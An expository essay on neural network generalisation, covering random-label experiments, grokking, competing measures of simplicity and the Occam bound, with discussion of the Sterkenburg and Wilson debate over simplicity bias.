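# Simplicity, generality and why neural networks generalise

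## Why a network that can memorise learns a rule instead

Generalisation is a trained model's accuracy on data it was not trained on. Neural networks, the models behind image recognition and chatbots, often generalise well, and there is no agreed explanation of why. Many are large enough to store every training example separately, the way a phone book stores numbers. A network that did only this would be perfectly accurate on the training data but no better than guessing on new data. Ordinary training could produce such a network, but usually doesn't. Two common explanations are that networks are biased towards simple functions, and that training strengthens the parts of a network that serve many examples at once. It is unclear whether these are different explanations.

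### Weights, training and circuits

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. To classify an image, it takes a list of pixel values, transforms them through layers of arithmetic, and outputs a score for each possible label. Each setting of the weights gives one function from images to labels. A standard test case is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and keep the other 10,000 to test the network on new images.

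Training starts from random weights. A loss function puts a number on how wrong the network's outputs are, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) brings that number down a little at a time. At each step it takes a small batch of training examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights a short way in that direction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L_B(w)$$

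Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $L_B$ for the loss on batch $B$, and $\eta$ for the step size. Engineers often add weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. A weight then stays large only while the training examples keep pushing it away from zero.

Training data alone don't determine which function a learner should choose. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, point out that any number of classifiers fit a given sample perfectly but differ everywhere else. For example, given 50,000 training pictures, one such classifier labels all of them correctly and labels every other picture "frog". A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one such function over another. This bias can be a hard restriction, such as allowing only straight lines, or a soft preference. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is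 Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates a soft preference with a polynomial that has very many terms and a penalty that grows with the order of the term. The curve can bend as much as it needs to fit the data, but it stays straight if the points lie on a line.

Researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks describe what they find in terms of circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, whose nodes are components or the things they represent and whose edges are the flow of information between them. This section uses the term for a part of a trained network that carries out one identifiable computation. The boundaries are not always sharp. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the circuit a search finds can depend heavily on the chosen performance measure and cut-off,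 so claims about how many circuits a network contains need some caution.

An attention head is a good small example of a circuit. Attention heads are components of the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, and they move information between positions in a sequence of symbols. McCormick (2025), drawing on earlier work on transformer circuits, separates a head into two largely independent computations. The query-key part determines which symbols the head attends to, and the output-value part determines what the head writes into the output once it attends to them. In the simplest case, the head works as a key that detects a particular input and a value that writes a particular output. If the key responds to one training example and the value writes that example's label, the head is a memorised entry. This makes it a shallow circuit, which is one that serves one or a few training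 examples. If the key and value together give the right output for thousands of examples, the head is a general circuit.

### The random-label experiment

Classical learning theory does explain generalisation, on one condition. The class of functions available to the learner must have limited capacity, meaning limited ability to fit arbitrary labels. One measure of capacity is the empirical Rademacher complexity. For a class $H$ of functions that answer $+1$ or $-1$, and $n$ examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

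$$R(H) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{s \in \{-1,+1\}^n} \max_{h \in H} \frac{s_1 h(x_1) + \dots + s_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

To measure how well a class of functions can fit noise, we give each example $x_i$ a label $s_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ by coin toss, find the function in the class that agrees best with those labels, and average that agreement over all possible coin tosses. If the average is close to zero, the class cannot fit noise, and good results on the training data are strong evidence of good results on new data. If it is close to one, the theory gives no guarantee.

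In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran a test very like this coin-toss one on the networks of their day. They kept the images, architecture and SGD settings but replaced every training label with a random one, which left no relation between image and label for a network to learn. The figures below come from runs without weight decay or the other standard methods of preventing overfitting.

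| Network and data | Training labels | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 52.39% | 10% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 10.48% | 10% |
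| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, so the last row means that a network fitted over a million random labels. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor, and the networks also fitted images of pure noise. The same paper contains a proof that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can represent any labelling of $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with its images cropped as in the experiment, that is about 102,000 weights, while the small Inception network had 1.65 million.

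Networks trained with SGD made almost no errors on training data with random labels. They would have made many if SGD could reach only a low-capacity set of functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that this result rules out one possible defence of the classical account, that the architecture's full capacity is irrelevant because SGD may only ever reach a small, well-behaved part of it.

Weight decay and similar methods do not explain most of the network's success on new data either. On CIFAR-10 with true labels, using both weight decay and random cropping of the images gave the small Inception network a useful but modest gain in accuracy on new data, from 85.75% to 89.05%. The networks in the first and third rows of the table both fit the true labels perfectly, yet one is 33 percentage points more accurate on new images, so architecture must supply part of the inductive bias.

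Ten years after the experiment, researchers still disagree about what it means. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theorems still hold but do not apply here, because their condition is not met. They say the common answer in the literature is a hidden preference for simple functions among all those that fit, and they dispute that this explains as much as it seems to. Wilson accepts that answer and denies that the result ever called for a rethink. He shows that a polynomial of order 150 can fit pure noise and also describe structured data sensibly, and he reproduces the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly altered labels using a Gaussian process, a much older statistical model. These examples establish that a flexible model with a soft preference for simplicity is enough to produce the pattern, but they do not explain what that preference is in a network trained by SGD or where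 it comes from.

Researchers now also use random labels to study memorisation. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes accuracy on random labels as a practical measure of how much each layer of a network memorises. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on each version of CIFAR-10. Networks trained on true labels gave similar answers on new pictures. Those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures but disagreed on new ones, even as each network's confidence grew. Something therefore leads separate runs to similar functions when the data contain a rule, whereas without a rule the outcome depends on the starting weights.

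*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training on true labels gives a network's inner layers low rank, meaning that their weights act along few independent directions, while training on random labels gives them much higher rank. This hints that the solution for real data is simpler, at least by this measure.

Attri and Guth found that a network needs *fewer* passes through its training set as the set grows, even when the labels are random. They fitted the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy with the curve $a + b/n$, where $n$ is the size of the training set. For random labels, under fixed training settings, the curve gives roughly 59 passes with 3,125 pictures and 36 with 50,000. The number would not change if the network stored each example separately, like an entry in a phone book. Learning one example evidently helps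 the network learn unrelated ones, but Attri and Guth do not claim to know the mechanism.

Real tasks usually require both learning rules and memorising facts. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) gives the example of English verbs, where "jumped" follows a rule but "went" has to be memorised. In the paper's mathematical model, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are random facts and the rest follow a rule. A single network with enough spare capacity can learn the rule and memorise the facts at the same time. Zhang and colleagues had seen something similar when they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. Their networks fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and accuracy on new pictures fell gradually as the share of wrong labels grew. So a network that learns a rule may still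 memorise what the rule does not cover.

### Grokking

In the random-label experiment, memorising and generalising happen in separate runs. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that a single network can memorise first and generalise much later. Their best-known task is division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on the whole numbers from 0 to 96 that wraps round at 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. They trained a small transformer on a random half of the entries and tested it on the other half. Each number appeared to the network as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4, so it had to work out the missing entries from the ones it was given, rather as in a Sudoku.

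Within 1,000 steps the network was almost perfect on the training half of the table. At 100,000 steps it still showed very little sign of success on the other half. Its accuracy there reached the same level only after nearly a million steps, about a thousand times as many. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised half of the table. Power and colleagues called this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

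The delay depends on the set-up, and the run with the thousandfold gap was an extreme case. It left out weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin. In other runs weight decay helped most, more than halving the number of examples the network needed compared with most other changes to training. The share of the table in the training set also mattered a great deal. On a related task, composing permutations of five objects, when the training share was around 25 to 30%, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore multiply the time by between five and eight. With ample data the gap shrank, and the two accuracy curves rose more or less together.

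On some operations, the network never generalised within the training budget. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, it only memorised its examples, even when trained on 95% of the table. Training may therefore fail to find a rule even when its formula is short.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed it in Gaussian processes and linear regression. When grokking occurs, training accuracy is already close to perfect, so a better score on the training examples cannot be what distinguishes the rule from the memorised table.

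### Two candidate causes

Simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure. Memorising half of the division table takes 4,656 separate entries, whereas the rule takes one line and also gives the other half. If the architecture, the random starting weights or SGD makes a simple function more likely than a complicated one that fits equally well, a network will tend to learn the rule wherever the data contain one. Random labels have no short description, so a network that fits them has to learn a complicated function, and its answers on new pictures are worthless. To explain generalisation this way, we need a measure of simplicity that applies to networks and a reason to expect functions that are simple by that measure to be right about new data.

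Generality bias is a tendency of training to strengthen circuits with high coverage, where coverage is the number of training examples for which a circuit gives the right output. A memorised entry has a coverage of one, so SGD reinforces it only when its own example comes up, whereas all 4,656 training examples reinforce a circuit that performs the division. Over many steps, the general circuit should come to dominate. But because coverage counts only training examples, a circuit that packs a thousand memorised answers into one mechanism has a coverage of a thousand and may still fail on every new pair. This account too must therefore explain how high coverage leads to generalisation.

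The two accounts are hard to tell apart on the evidence so far. Meaningless labels offer neither a short rule nor a shared pattern that would let one circuit handle many examples. In the division task, the rule is shorter than the table and also gives every entry correctly. A circuit that replaces thousands of memorised entries may be simple because it is general, in which case "simplicity" and "generality" would be two names for one cause. But there is some reason to treat them as separate. A preference for simple functions could already be present in the random starting weights, whereas reinforcement by many examples can act only during training. A circuit could also be complicated yet handle most of the training set, or be very simple yet handle only a few examples.

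## What "simple" can mean for a function, a circuit or a set of weights

Whether networks prefer simple functions depends on how one measures simplicity. Researchers use at least half a dozen measures, and two of them can rank the same pair of functions in opposite orders. The measures also apply to different things. Program length applies to a function, which here means just a complete list of inputs and outputs; weight norm applies to one network that computes the function; and capacity applies to a class of functions.

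Boolean functions of seven inputs are a convenient test case because each one is small enough to write out in full. Each input is 0 or 1, so there are $2^7 = 128$ combinations of inputs, and a function outputs 0 or 1 for each combination. Its truth table is a column of 128 bits, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The examples below use three of them. The constant function always outputs 0. Parity outputs 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. A random table takes its 128 outputs from coin tosses.

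### Program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. If $U(p)$ is the output of program $p$ in language $U$, then

$$K_U(x) = \min \{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}$$

A program for the constant function prints 128 zeros. A program for parity is only slightly longer: it counts the ones in each row and prints whether the count is odd. A program for a random table can usually do no better than list all 128 bits. Fewer than $2^{118}$ programs are shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one table in 1,024 can have a program that short.

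The choice of language changes the answer by a limited amount. For any two general-purpose languages $U$ and $V$,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of an interpreter for $V$ written in $U$. This constant is the same for every $x$, so it hardly matters for a very long object. For a 128-bit table it can matter more than everything else, since an interpreter is usually much longer than 128 bits. One can even design a language in which a one-bit program prints a chosen random table.

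No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, so experiments use substitutes based on compression. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, use a Lempel–Ziv measure, related to the methods behind zip files. The basic measure reads the truth table from top to bottom and cuts it into phrases, ending each phrase at the first bit that makes it different from everything before. More phrases mean less repetition. The constant function gives 2 phrases, parity gives 13, and a random table typically gives a little over 20. Parity comes out more than halfway to random, although its shortest program is almost as short as the constant's, because Lempel–Ziv detects repeated stretches of bits but can't detect that a table comes from counting the 1s in each input.

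*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) compared several measures of simplicity on seven-input functions. The measures correlated but differed in which regularities they captured. The researchers consider it an open question which measure best matches the regularities of real data.

### Gates, flipped inputs and weight norm

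Another measure of a function is the size of the smallest Boolean circuit that computes it. A Boolean circuit is a wiring diagram of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The constant function needs no gates. Parity needs six, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Almost every random table needs more than ten. In a ten-gate circuit, each gate has one of 16 types and takes each of its two inputs from at most 16 places, which are the seven original inputs and up to nine earlier gates. That gives at most $2^{12}$ choices per gate and $2^{120}$ circuits, enough for only one in 256 of the $2^{128}$ possible tables. For a circuit inside a trained network, the nearest equivalent to this measure is the number of components and connections it uses.

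Parity needs few gates here only because the gates can work in sequence. If the circuit must instead be a single OR of several ANDs, each of which tests some of the inputs, parity needs 64 ANDs, one for every row with output 1. Changing any single input changes the answer, so no AND can cover two rows. No function of seven inputs needs more than 64. Parity is therefore close to the simplest function or among the most complicated, depending on the permitted depth.

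Valle Pérez and colleagues also looked at how sensitive a function is to changes in its input. One version counts how many of the seven inputs would change the output if flipped individually, averaged over all rows. The count is 0 for the constant function, about 3.5 for a random table and 7 for parity, so parity is more complicated than random by this measure. This partly explains why many networks find parity hard to learn despite its short program. The rows most similar to any given row all have the opposite output, and any six of the inputs, without the seventh, carry no information about the answer, so working out part of the rule doesn't improve a network's predictions.

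Weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and weight decay pushes it down. It belongs to a setting of the weights, because different settings can compute the same function. Consider two small networks that output $+1$ when parity is 1 and $-1$ when it is 0. Both use ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. In one network, seven neurons all receive the total $s$ of the inputs:

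$$f(s) = -1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) - \dots + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-6)$$

The output zigzags between $-1$ and $+1$ as $s$ goes from 0 to 7. The other network is a lookup table with 64 neurons, each of which responds to exactly one of the rows with parity 1. The two networks give the same output on all 128 inputs, but the squared weight norm, including the constant terms, is 241 for the zigzag and 1,217 for the lookup table.

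Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the weight norm but not the function. In practice, weight norm can also predict generalisation in the wrong direction. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of training settings. Larger norms went with a smaller gap between accuracy on training data and on new data.

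### Share of weight space and the learning coefficient

The share of weight space measures how easily a function turns up by chance. Mingard and colleagues define it as the probability that a network computes $f$ when its weights $\theta$ are drawn at random from the distribution used to start training:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\,\text{network with weights } \theta \text{ computes } f\,]\; P_{\text{start}}(\theta)\, d\theta$$

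Suppose a single neuron with two inputs $a$ and $b$ outputs 1 when $w_1 a + w_2 b + w_3 > 0$, and each weight is drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. The exact shares are 13/48 for each of the two constant functions, 2/48 for OR and 1/48 for AND. Parity of two inputs, also called XOR, has a share of zero because no choice of the three weights produces it, so having a short program doesn't guarantee that a function has a large share.

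The gap between OR and AND comes only from coding the inputs as 0 and 1. If the inputs are $-1$ and $+1$, flipping the sign of $w_3$ turns every AND neuron into an OR neuron, and the two shares become equal.

For larger networks, one has to estimate the shares by sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion random weight settings for a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and counted how often each function appeared. The average share over all $2^{128}$ functions is about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, so sampling can detect only functions whose share is far above average. They also cite an upper limit from algorithmic information theory, $P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$, where $\tilde{K}$ is a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network. This limit caps the share of complicated functions but sets no minimum for simple ones, so a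 simple function such as parity can still be rare.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, supplies a measure of how precisely the weights must be set. Take a setting of the weights at which the average loss is at a local minimum, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

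$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\, \varepsilon^{\lambda} \left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and $m$ is a whole number that matters much less. Halving the tolerated loss means specifying the weights with roughly $\lambda$ more bits. In an ordinary model where all $d$ weights matter independently, $\lambda = d/2$. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$, so a low $\lambda$ roughly means that few weights affect the loss. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2025) gives a practical way to estimate $\lambda$ and applies it to image models, language models and linear networks with up to 100 million weights.

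It is tempting to read a low learning coefficient as a simple function. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, calls this a type error, since the same function can have a high or a low coefficient depending on the architecture. His example is a polynomial with redundant parameters, but a model with one weight is enough to make the point:

$$f_w(x) = (1 - w^3)\,x^2$$

The model computes the zero function at $w = 1$ and $x^2$ at $w = 0$. With squared error, the loss grows like $(w-1)^2$ around $w = 1$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ there. It grows like $w^6$ around $w = 0$, so $\lambda = 1/6$ there. By this measure, $x^2$ is simpler than the zero function. If we replace $w^3$ with $w$ in the formula, the model can still compute the same functions, but both coefficients become $1/2$.

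Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, accepted the general point in his reply to Skalse. He said Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify a machine from scratch, while the learning coefficient measures the information needed to refine weights that are already almost right. Skalse expects low learning coefficients and simple functions to go together in real neural networks, and denies only that the theory's mathematics establishes this.

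For the three example functions, the measures give these results:

| Measure | What it applies to | Constant | Parity | Random table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | a function, in a fixed language | very short | very short | about 128 bits |
| Lempel–Ziv phrases | a truth table, in a fixed row order | 2 | 13 | a little over 20 |
| Two-input gates | a function, with fixed gate types | 0 | 6 | almost always more than 10 |
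| ANDs joined by one OR | a function, at a fixed depth | 0 | 64 | fewer than 64 |
| Inputs that change the output if flipped | a function, with a fixed input code | 0 | 7 | about 3.5 |
| Squared weight norm, hand-built network | one setting of the weights | 1 | 241 | about 1,200 |
| Share of weight space | a function, in a given network | large | depends on the network | usually tiny |
| Learning coefficient | one setting of the weights, for a given task | depends on the network | depends on the network | depends on the network |

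All the measures that give a definite ranking rank the constant function as the simplest. But they disagree so much about parity that the claim "networks prefer simple functions" can be true by one measure and false by another.

### Why "the simpler model" needs a language

Every measure in the table depends on a choice that the function doesn't determine. Program length depends on the programming language, and circuit size depends on the set of gates. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the advice to prefer the simpler model has no definite meaning until someone chooses an encoding.

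A function's gate count and sensitivity depend on how its inputs are encoded. Suppose we replace the seventh of seven inputs with the parity of all seven. No information is lost, because the old seventh input is the parity of the seven new ones. Computing the original parity now means copying the new seventh input, which takes no gates and depends on only one input. Recovering the old seventh input, which used to be a simple copy, now takes six gates and has the maximum sensitivity. The two truth tables give no reason to prefer either code, though an engineer who knows what the inputs stand for would have reasons to prefer the original.

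Changing the language can't reverse a large enough difference in simplicity. Storing 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels takes about 166,000 bits. If translating between two languages takes a few thousand bits, a rule of a few thousand bits is simpler than the stored labels in both languages. But when two rules that fit the training data have similar lengths, the choice of language can change which one is simpler. To predict which one a network will learn, we need to know the language that matches the network's inductive bias.

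### Simple classes and simple members

Capacity avoids much of this difficulty because it is measured for a whole class of functions, not for each function in it. The empirical Rademacher complexity introduced earlier measures how well the best function in a class can match labels chosen by coin toss. A class with a single member has a Rademacher complexity of zero, whether that member is the constant function, parity or a random table, because one fixed function agrees with coin tosses no better than chance on average. The class of all $2^{128}$ functions has the maximum value of one, even though it includes the constant function.

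A class of functions can also have a very short description and unlimited capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a standard example, the sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have one adjustable parameter. Each curve labels a point $+$ where it is positive and $-$ where it is negative. Setting $\alpha = 1101\pi$ gives the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 the labels $+$, $-$ and $-$, because $\sin(110.1\pi)$ is positive and $\sin(11.01\pi)$ and $\sin(1.101\pi)$ are negative. The digits of 1101 encode these labels from right to left. After the final 1, which is always there, a 0 stands for $+$ and a 1 for $-$. With more digits, the same method can give any labels to any number of points in the sequence 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on.

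The VC dimension, another measure of capacity, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. The sine curves have infinite VC dimension. The number of parameters doesn't reflect this because a single real number can hold an unlimited amount of information. Counting the digits of $\alpha$ would show that the curve acts as a lookup table.

The opposite case is a small class made only of complicated functions, such as 1,000 random tables chosen before seeing any data. Almost all of them need about 128 bits to write down, yet the class can label at most nine rows in every possible way, since ten rows have 1,024 labellings. The classical guarantees apply to this class exactly as they would to 1,000 simple functions. In 2020, Daniel Herrmann used the same idea to define an "Anti-Occam" algorithm in *PAC* learning, a standard framework for such guarantees. The algorithm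 considers only a fixed number of the most complex hypotheses, and he argues that it learns just as well as one that considers the simplest. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a reply to him, observes that his argument works for any bounded set of hypotheses, complex or not, provided that the reason for choosing the set has nothing to do with simplicity.

If every function in a class is simple, the class must be small. There are fewer than $2^{20}$ programs shorter than 20 bits, for example, so the functions they compute can label at most 19 rows in every possible way. The converse doesn't hold, because a small class can consist entirely of complicated functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues quote Judea Pearl's remark from 1978 that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental" to arguments from capacity. So theorems about small classes don't by themselves show that a simple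 function from a huge class will predict new data correctly.

### Does a function have a simplicity of its own?

Most of the measures so far describe a function through something that computes it, such as a program, a set of gates or a network. Zach Furman holds that there is no other way to describe one. His *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) proposes that training searches for simple programs that explain the data. He defines a program as a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which acts on only a few inputs. The limit is essential because a piece that took every input at once could be a lookup table. He compares the architecture to a generic grid of logic components and the learned weights to the configuration that turns the grid into a specific circuit.

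Furman argues that the claim about training should be about simple programs, with simple functions as a consequence. A function is simple if at least one short program, out of all possible programs, computes it. But SGD has access only to the program that the current weights implement and the nearby ones that a small step can reach. Two weight settings may also compute exactly the same function and still develop differently as training continues.

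The two parity networks above support the claim about training. A training step on a row with parity 1 mostly adjusts the neuron that responds to that row in the lookup network, but in the zigzag network it adjusts weights that many other rows also use. If both networks were trained with one row's label changed, their outputs would start out identical and then diverge, which a measure based only on their initial outputs could not predict.

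The more general claim, that a function's simplicity can only be stated through its implementations, is too strong. Sensitivity to flipped inputs requires only the truth table. Zhang, Li and colleagues propose another measure of this kind, the effective degree, which also works for large networks. They blend one data point gradually into another, record the network's outputs along the way, and fit a polynomial to each output. If $c_k$ is the coefficient of the term of degree $k$, the effective degree is

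$$\mathrm{ED} = \sum_k k\,|c_k|$$

averaged over many pairs of data points. A network whose outputs change almost in a straight line scores low. Two networks with the same outputs get the same score, however different their weights. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, effective degree tracked the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new data more closely than weight norm did.

These measures also depend on a choice of language, as Furman could object. Sensitivity depends on the input code, as the recoded parity function shows, and effective degree depends on the choice of polynomials and on what counts as a straight path between two inputs. But choosing how to describe inputs is different from choosing an implementation of the function. Furman's own proposal also needs a list of permitted pieces to determine which of two programs is simpler. He has no such list for continuous weights, though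 he hopes singular learning theory can help supply one. The learning coefficient does at least apply to the right object, a particular setting of the weights, but a low value does not establish that the function those weights compute is simple in any other sense.

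## Why a preference for simplicity should help, and what the proofs leave out

A network's bias towards simple functions explains generalisation only if simple functions tend to be right about new data. One theorem connects simplicity to accuracy when "simple" means having a short description. It puts an upper limit on the error of any function that fits enough examples, and the limit is lower for functions with shorter descriptions. However, the proof does not depend on simplicity.

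### The Occam bound

Suppose a learner receives $m$ labelled examples that come independently from the same source as the new data. Before looking at them, we give every function $h$ a weight $P(h)$, so that all the weights add up to at most 1. We also choose a small number $\delta$, the chance of being misled that we are willing to accept. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function that fits all $m$ examples has an error on new data of at most

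$$\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{m}$$

This is the Occam bound. Anselm Blumer and colleagues published a version in 1987 for a finite set of functions with equal weights.

The proof starts with a function whose true error is above some level $\varepsilon$. It gets each example right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it fits all $m$ of them with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If we set $\varepsilon$ separately for each function $h$, using the expression above, then $e^{-\varepsilon m}$ equals $\delta P(h)$. A function whose error exceeds its own level therefore fits the data with probability at most $\delta P(h)$. Since the weights $P(h)$ add up to at most 1, the probability that at least one such function fits is at most $\delta$.

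To turn this into a statement about simplicity, we describe each function by a string of $L$ bits in a fixed language and set $P(h) = 2^{-L}$. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no function's string is the beginning of another's. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the limits are:

| Length of description | Limit on error |
|---|---|
| 200 bits | 1.4% |
| 2,000 bits | 13.9% |
| 7,200 bits | 50% |
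| 20,000 bits | 139% |

The last limit is uninformative, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. With two labels, guessing already achieves an error rate of 50%, so the bound is useless beyond about 7,200 bits.

A memorised table never gets a useful guarantee. Storing 10,000 random binary labels takes at least 10,000 bits, which gives a limit of 69%. Doubling the number of examples also doubles the length of the table, so the limit stays at 69%. For a 200-bit rule, doubling the number of examples halves the limit to 0.7%.

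Wilson gives a version for functions that make some mistakes on the training data. Their true error is at most their training error plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

For the 200-bit rule this adds 8.5 percentage points, so the guarantee is much weaker than the 1.4% for a perfect fit.

### The proof works for any weights fixed in advance

The proof requires the weights to add up to at most 1 and to be fixed before anyone sees the data, but any functions can receive the large weights. Suppose we label every possible input by tossing a coin and give the resulting table a weight of one half. The table has no short description, but if it fits 10,000 examples, the bound still limits its error to 0.05%. This is sound, because a function with an error of 1% would get all 10,000 examples right with a probability below one in $10^{43}$. However, a table of coin tosses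 will practically never fit real labels. The guarantee comes from having put substantial weight on a function that then fits the data.

The proof fails if we choose the weights after seeing the training data. Suppose we looked at the CIFAR-10 training pictures and then gave all the weight to the first section's classifier, which calls every new picture a frog. The formula would put its error below 0.01%, when its real error is about 90%.

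The bound can also be useful when every model has the same weight. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) imagine an engineer who compares 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best. The formula for imperfect fits then gives a gap between held-out error and true error of at most 2.4 percentage points, with 99% probability. (The paper gives a looser 3.4.) However complicated the models are, the engineer avoids overfitting because the logarithm of 100 million is small compared with the 20,000 examples.

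Wilson says that the weights need not describe how the data arose, and that the network need not use them in training. A poor choice of weights makes the limit looser, but the limit still holds.

Every choice of weights is a preference for simplicity in some language. At most $2^L$ functions can have a weight of $2^{-L}$ or more, so we can always invent a language that gives the heavily weighted functions short descriptions. But "simple" then means only "heavily weighted in advance", and any explanation of why the preference helps has to come from the reason for choosing that language.

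The choice of programming language matters for smaller datasets. A translator of $c$ bits between two languages adds up to $c \ln 2 / m$ to the limit, so for CIFAR-10, with $m = 50{,}000$ training pictures, a kilobyte adds up to 11 percentage points. Wilson regards the choice as minor because a translator takes kilobytes at most, while modern datasets can take terabytes.

### Simple classes and the argument of Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn

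The classical theorems about capacity justify a different preference, for classes of functions with limited capacity. With high probability, every function in such a class has a training error close to its true error, a property called uniform convergence. If the class contains no good function, the training error will probably be high, so the user can tell that the class was a bad choice.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, bases a justification of Occam's razor on this. To get such a guarantee, a learner has to use a small class of functions or divide a large one into a series of smaller classes and accept a worse fit in exchange for staying in a low-capacity class. The second procedure, structural risk minimisation, adds to each function's training error a penalty that grows with the capacity of the smallest class containing the function. The argument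 justifies preferring simplicity as a means to this guarantee, without assuming that the truth is simple.

Deep learning meets neither condition, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. The random-label experiment showed that the class is not small, and a network that fits its training data perfectly has not sacrificed any fit. If a fraction $q$ of all labels is wrong at random, no classifier can predict new labels with an error below $q$. A network with zero training error therefore has an error of at least $q$ on new data, however many examples it trains on, so no theorem can guarantee a smaller gap between the two errors.

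So researchers have looked for an explanation in the inductive bias that selects one function from the many that fit the training data perfectly. For linear models, SGD provably selects the solution with the smallest weight norm. Mikhail Belkin suggests more generally that good learners select the smoothest function that fits. Wilson and Goldblum propose a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity. In each case, the researchers call the bias a preference for simplicity and treat it as the reason for good generalisation.

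Sterkenburg and colleagues dispute the last step because these tie-breakers apply to single functions or weight settings, not to classes. They know of no theorem for single functions comparable to uniform convergence for classes. Without one, "simple functions generalise well" is a substantial assumption about the data, and calling it Occam's razor makes it look like a proven principle.

### The reply from compression

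The Occam bound does apply to single functions. Wilson and Goldblum and colleagues give each function a prior weight that falls with its Kolmogorov complexity, roughly $P(h) = 2^{-K(h)}$. Since $K(h)$ can't be computed, they use an upper limit, which is the size of a compressed file that reproduces the trained network, not counting the fixed code that unpacks it. They can then calculate the bound from the training error and file size of a network trained by any method. An uncompressed file is far too big to give a useful bound, since a million weights of 32 bits each take 32 million bits. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on how far the network can be compressed without losing accuracy.

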